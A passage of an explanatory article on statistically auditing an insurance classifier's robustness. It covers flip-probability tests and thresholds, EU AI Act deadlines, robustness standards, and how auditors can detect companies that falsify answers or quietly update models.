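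The auditor can test the developer's claim that the classifier is such a tree. The rounded coefficients predict the label of every input, so the auditor can compare these predictions with the classifier's answers on new random inputs. If 600 predictions in a row are correct, the share of wrong predictions is at most 0.5% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The calculated flip probability is then off by at most one percentage point, since the prediction can be wrong for either x or its noisy copy. The audit takes about 2,000 queries, whereas random sampling needs 18,445 pairs for the same guarantee. The number of checks is proportional to 1/ε, so the claimed rate is possible for classifiers that are simple enough to reconstruct. If more than a few predictions are wrong, the auditor must return to random sampling.

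## From an estimate to an audit finding

An estimated flip probability becomes an audit finding when the auditor compares it with a robustness claim. An auditor can't test the claim that "the classifier is robust to small changes in income", because it doesn't specify which classifier, whose incomes, how small the changes are, or how often the prediction may flip. Owotogbe and colleagues also expect a claim to include an acceptance criterion, the result that counts as good enough. The table gives a complete claim for the medical insurer.

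| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| System and version | The approval classifier, version 4.1, as it answers live applications |
| Inputs | The first insurer's applications from the first half of 2026, all equally likely |
| Transformations | Add or subtract 20 euros of yearly income, each with probability one half |
| Behaviour | The label, "approve" or "deny", stays the same |
| Measure | Flip probability |
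| Threshold | Below 2% |
| Confidence | 95% |

Leaving out a row can make the claim ambiguous. Without the row on inputs, for instance, the claim would be true of the first insurer, at 0.5%, and false of the second, at 10%.

### Testing the claim

The auditor first assumes the claim is false, meaning the flip probability is at least 2%, and calculates how likely the observed result would then be. At exactly 2%, the chance of no flips is 5.03% for 148 independent pairs and 4.93% (0.98¹⁴⁹) for 149. Higher flip probabilities make this chance even lower. So 149 pairs without a flip support the claim at 95% confidence, and testing them takes 298 queries. The test would need 228 pairs for 99% confidence, or 299 pairs for a 1% threshold at 95% confidence.

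A test that permits no flips often fails good classifiers. The first insurer's classifier has a flip probability a quarter of the 2% threshold, but it would pass such a test on 149 pairs only 47% of the time. If the auditor permits one flip, the required number of pairs rises to 236, because a classifier with a flip probability of exactly 2% must still pass less than 5% of the time. The table shows how often a classifier passes when its true flip probability is 0.5% or 1%.

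| Flips permitted | Pairs required | Passes if the flip probability is 0.5% | Passes if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% | 39% |
| 10 | 845 | Over 99% | 77% |

All four tests protect equally well against passing a classifier at 2%. The larger tests mainly benefit a company whose classifier should pass, so the company may be willing to pay for the extra queries.

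The auditor has to choose the number of permitted flips before the test. Suppose an auditor plans for 149 pairs and no flips, sees one flip, and then adds 87 pairs, for a total of 236, to try to pass the classifier under the one-flip rule. A classifier with a flip probability of 2% now has two chances to pass, and passes 7.5% of the time. Repeated audits raise that chance further. If a company commissions ten separate 149-pair audits of the same classifier, there is a 40% chance that at least one finds no flips, and the company could publish only that one.

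### Supported, refuted or undecided

Failing to support a claim does not refute it. If one of 149 pairs flips, the estimate is 0.7%, well below the 2% threshold, but the 95% upper limit is 3.1%, so the true value could easily be on either side of the threshold. To refute the claim at the same confidence, the auditor needs a result that would occur at most 5% of the time if the flip probability were 2% or less. Seven or more flips in 149 pairs would meet this standard, since they would occur at most 3.1% of the time. Six or more would not, since they could occur 8% of the time.

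The 149-pair test therefore has three outcomes: zero flips support the claim, seven or more refute it, and one to six leave it undecided. An audit report with only "pass" and "fail" groups the undecided classifiers with those whose claims were refuted. A regulator may still refuse to approve an undecided classifier, since the company has to show that the classifier meets the threshold, but the report should not describe it as unstable.

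A 95% confidence level also does not mean that a supported claim has a 95% chance of being true. Suppose companies submit 90 classifiers with a flip probability of exactly 2% and 10 with a flip probability of 0.1%. About four of the 90 and nine of the 10 would pass the 149-pair test, so roughly a third of the supported claims would be false even though the test worked as designed.

### Who sets the threshold

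Whether the threshold should be 2% or 0.2% depends on how much harm a changed decision does, how often the input change occurs in practice, and how much it would cost to make the classifier more stable, so statistics cannot determine it. If every one of 200,000 applications a year contained an error of 20 euros, a flip probability of 2% would mean 4,000 changed decisions. A company may find this acceptable because it bears few of the consequences, but an applicant who loses her insurance may disagree.

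Whoever sets the threshold should do so before seeing the results. After seeing one flip in 149 pairs, a company could choose to claim a flip probability below 3.2%, and the data would appear to support it. Owotogbe and colleagues call for practical guidance on choosing thresholds, and for organisational or regulatory rules on who is responsible for decisions about risk, but they do not propose any thresholds.

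European law also sets no numerical limit. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as Owotogbe and colleagues summarise it, requires every high-risk system to have "appropriate" robustness, along with accuracy and cybersecurity, and to be consistent in all three. Article 16 makes the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, responsible for compliance. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because "appropriate" specifies neither a measure nor a limit, a provider would have to choose both and be ready to justify them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework is voluntary, and it also does not specify how to carry out a robustness audit.

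### When the European duties apply

Article 15 of the AI Act does not yet bind anyone, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The regulation has been in force since 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text.

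For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The previous date was 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives both new dates and notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. An auditor who examines a credit classifier in late 2026 can therefore test it against the company's own claim or a contract, but cannot yet report a breach of Article 15.

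### Standards for robustness

A harmonised standard could make "appropriate" more precise. The European Commission requests such standards, and authorities presume that a provider that follows one meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Robustness is the seventh item in the Commission's request for the AI Act, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*.

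No such standard for robustness exists yet. Part 2 of the planned standard EN 18229 was originally a draft called "Accuracy and robustness", whose comment period closed in January 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). By July, Part 2 dealt with transparency instead, and *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed no part on robustness among the main standards under development.

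Robustness has since returned as Part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists no draft and gives the project's start date as 4 August 2026, just under 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply. The European standards bodies had already decided in October 2025 to speed up their work on AI, a step that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. Even a finished standard might specify how to measure robustness and leave the threshold to the provider.

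The international ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks is further along:

- Part 1 is an overview from 2021. The European bodies approved it as a technical report in December 2023, as CEN-CENELEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) records.
- Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove that a network has a robustness property. Genorma's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* describes its scope as how to select, apply and manage such methods.
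- Part 3 covers statistical methods, which include estimates from random samples. It is still a draft, and DIN's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026) dates the current edition to February 2026.

The part of ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* that is closest to estimating a flip probability is the one still in draft. This draft presents statistical methods as a way to explore many inputs and to reinforce any other robustness assessment.

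### What practitioners expect from an audit

Without an official procedure, auditors can use the 43 requirements, in 16 categories, that Owotogbe and colleagues compiled in 2026. They screened 2,890 records of published research, read 606 studies in full and derived the requirements from the 74 they kept. One requirement is that the auditor define the claim, the system boundary, the types of disturbance, the assumptions and any exclusions. Another is an independent review with enough access for the intended claim.

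They then invited 1,720 people with relevant experience, found through GitHub and LinkedIn, to rate each requirement on a five-point scale. After excluding 15 of the 143 responses, they had 128 participants and 5,504 ratings, of which 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". They counted a requirement as strongly supported if its median rating was at least "agree" and at least 75% of its ratings were in agreement, and 41 of the 43 requirements met both conditions. They added a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers, in response to participants' comments, but participants did not rate it.

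The high agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. It is easy to agree that audits should be independent and use clear terms, and participants did not have to choose between requirements on a limited budget. Only about one in twelve of the people invited replied, and they may care more about robustness audits than those who did not. The literature search also required each study to mention practitioners and an interview or survey, which Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge could have excluded relevant work.

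They also state that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real robustness audits. The list can help an auditor notice that a claim lacks a system boundary or a date for reassessment, but it is unknown whether auditors who follow it catch more unstable classifiers.

### When the company recognises the pairs

A correct calculation can still produce a false finding if the company treats the auditor's queries differently from real applications. Paired queries are easy to recognise, because two applications that are identical except for 20 euros of income rarely arrive by chance. The company could store its answer to the first and return it for the second. The auditor would then see no flips, whatever the classifier does for real applicants.

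The deception works even if the insurer doesn't recognise every pair. Suppose the second insurer, with a flip probability of 10%, recognises 90% of the pairs. The auditor then sees flips in only 1% of pairs, and the insurer passes the 149-pair test 22% of the time. With 845 pairs and ten permitted flips, it passes 77% of the time. A larger sample makes the false finding more likely, because it measures the falsified rate more precisely.

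An auditor can make the pairs harder to recognise by sending the two applications weeks apart, through different accounts, in random order and among many unrelated queries. Sending only one application from each pair would hide the pairing completely but would usually make the measurement impossible. For the first insurer, adding or subtracting 20 euros turns about as many denials into approvals as approvals into denials. The approval rate hardly changes, so comparing the rates for original and altered applications would not reveal the flips.

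Audits of group fairness avoid this difficulty. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proves that the gap in approval rates between two groups does not depend on how the auditor pairs their members. The auditor can compare any elderly applicant with any young one, even if the two are not alike. The flip probability does depend on the pairing, because each altered application must be paired with the original it was made from.

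An auditor can detect a company that copies its answer to the most similar earlier query. Suppose the auditor sends one application 501 times, raising the income from 25,000 to 35,000 euros in steps of 20. If every answer copies the one before, the applicant with 35,000 euros gets the same label as the one with 25,000, which contradicts how the insurer treats real applicants. A more careful company could copy answers only within isolated pairs. Detecting this may require access to the system's internals, which was decisive against substituted answers in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues.

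Ajarra and Basu also study a company that falsifies answers depending on the auditor's running estimate of unfairness. They propose a version of their method that tolerates this, as long as the chance that any part of an answer is false stays below one half. That version would probably not help against a company that recognises every pair. If the flip probability is 10%, the company needs to falsify the answers for only one pair in ten, but those are all the pairs that would reveal a flip.

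### Limiting what the queries reveal

A company may also have an honest reason to restrict an audit. Someone who collects enough of a classifier's answers can train a copy of it, so an auditor's queries could expose a trade secret. Ajarra and Basu try to reduce this risk in audits of group fairness. The auditor submits one person from each group and learns how the two labels compare without seeing either one. For example, the auditor might learn that a young applicant got a better decision than an elderly one, or that both got the same.

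To use fewer queries, the auditor draws many such combinations of people at random and uses the earlier answers to decide which ones to send. The number of queries then grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error. Estimating an average generally requires on the order of 1/ε² queries, but the auditor can use fewer here because it starts with a known class of candidate models of limited complexity. The small decision trees in the discussion of Fourier coefficients allowed a similar reduction for the same reason.

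Ajarra and Basu prove that it is NP-complete to choose a limited set of these comparisons that would identify every candidate model. In their experiments, several models still fitted all the answers when the fairness estimate was already accurate. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and simple classifiers can still be easy to copy. An auditor who may choose the applications freely can find the insurer's cut-off by comparing an income of 20,000 euros with others. Once the auditor knows that the cut-off lies between 20,000 and 40,000 euros, 15 comparisons locate it to the nearest euro, since each one halves the range.

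Their results cover only group fairness, but the idea would suit a robustness audit well. An auditor can estimate the flip probability knowing only whether the two labels in each pair are the same. If a company answered "same" or "different" for random pairs, most answers would reveal little about where the cut-off lies. But these answers are harder to check than individual labels, which an auditor can compare with the decisions that real applicants received. A company could always answer "same" without contradicting any single decision.

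### When the model changes after the audit

A finding about version 4.1 does not automatically apply to version 4.2. Ajarra and Basu note that a comprehensive audit can take several months, during which the company may want to replace its model. They therefore ask the company to declare the class of models it might switch to. The auditor then uses the old model's answers to find either one model in that class with the same value of the audited property (weak auditing) or all such models (strong auditing).

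Their main results concern statistical parity, the gap in approval rates between groups. A short result also covers robust risk, the share of inputs for which at least one allowed transformation leads to a wrong label. The auditor measures the share of inputs for which, under some allowed transformation, one of the old and new models is right and the other is wrong. The difference between the two models' robust risks cannot exceed this rate of disagreement, whatever the set of transformations. Choosing a new model that rarely disagrees with the old one in this way therefore keeps the robust risk nearly the same.

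The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If each model fails on a different 10% of inputs, both have a robust risk of 10%, but they disagree on 20%. The method could therefore reject an update that is as robust as the old model. It also requires the old model's predictions on transformed inputs. For a large set of transformations, the auditor faces the same search problem as in any worst-case audit.

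Ajarra and Basu leave open which classes of models allow weak auditing of robust risk. They conjecture that a class allows it exactly when some measure of the class's complexity, which depends on the set of transformations, is finite. They define such a measure for statistical parity and prove the corresponding result, but they do not define one for robust risk, so the conjecture is not yet precise enough to prove or disprove.

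Another result on updates, from Ajarra and colleagues, covers statistical parity but not the flip probability, so it is not a guarantee of robustness. They prove that their Fourier auditor is "manipulation-proof", meaning that it identifies a large set of models the company could switch to without changing the audited property. For evenly split, independent features, statistical parity depends only on the age coefficient, so a company can change all the other coefficients without affecting it, even though the flip probability depends on nearly all the coefficients.

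An update to a classifier can leave a fairness finding intact but make a robustness finding wrong. Suppose the old classifier returns the majority of three features, one of which is age. The new one copies age if a second feature is "yes" and otherwise returns the parity of three other features. Both approve 75% of one age group and 25% of the other. But if each feature flips with probability 10%, the old classifier's label flips 13.6% of the time and the new one's flips 20.5% of the time.

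For the flip probability, a simple bound is available. A pair can flip under one version and not under the other only if the two versions disagree on the original or on its transformed copy. Therefore

|μ(new) − μ(old)| ≤ d + d′

where d is the share of original inputs on which the versions disagree and d′ is the share of transformed inputs. If the old flip probability is below 2% and the versions disagree on 0.5% of each, the new one is below 3%. That is not enough to support the original claim. It is usually better to repeat the test on the new version, which takes only 298 queries if no pair flips. The auditor should draw new inputs, since a developer who has seen the old pairs could train the new version to treat them consistently.

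The auditor also has to detect updates. If the company does not announce them, the auditor can store 299 random queries with their answers and send the queries again later. An update that changes 1% of all labels would alter at least one of these answers with 95% probability, but an update that changes 0.1% would go undetected 74% of the time. If the classifier's answers vary between runs, a single changed answer does not show that the classifier was updated, and the auditor has to compare the distributions of answers instead. A company that recognises the old queries could also hide an update by returning the old answers. A contract that obliges the company to report every change, including changes to models it buys from suppliers, would cover some of the cases that repeated queries miss.
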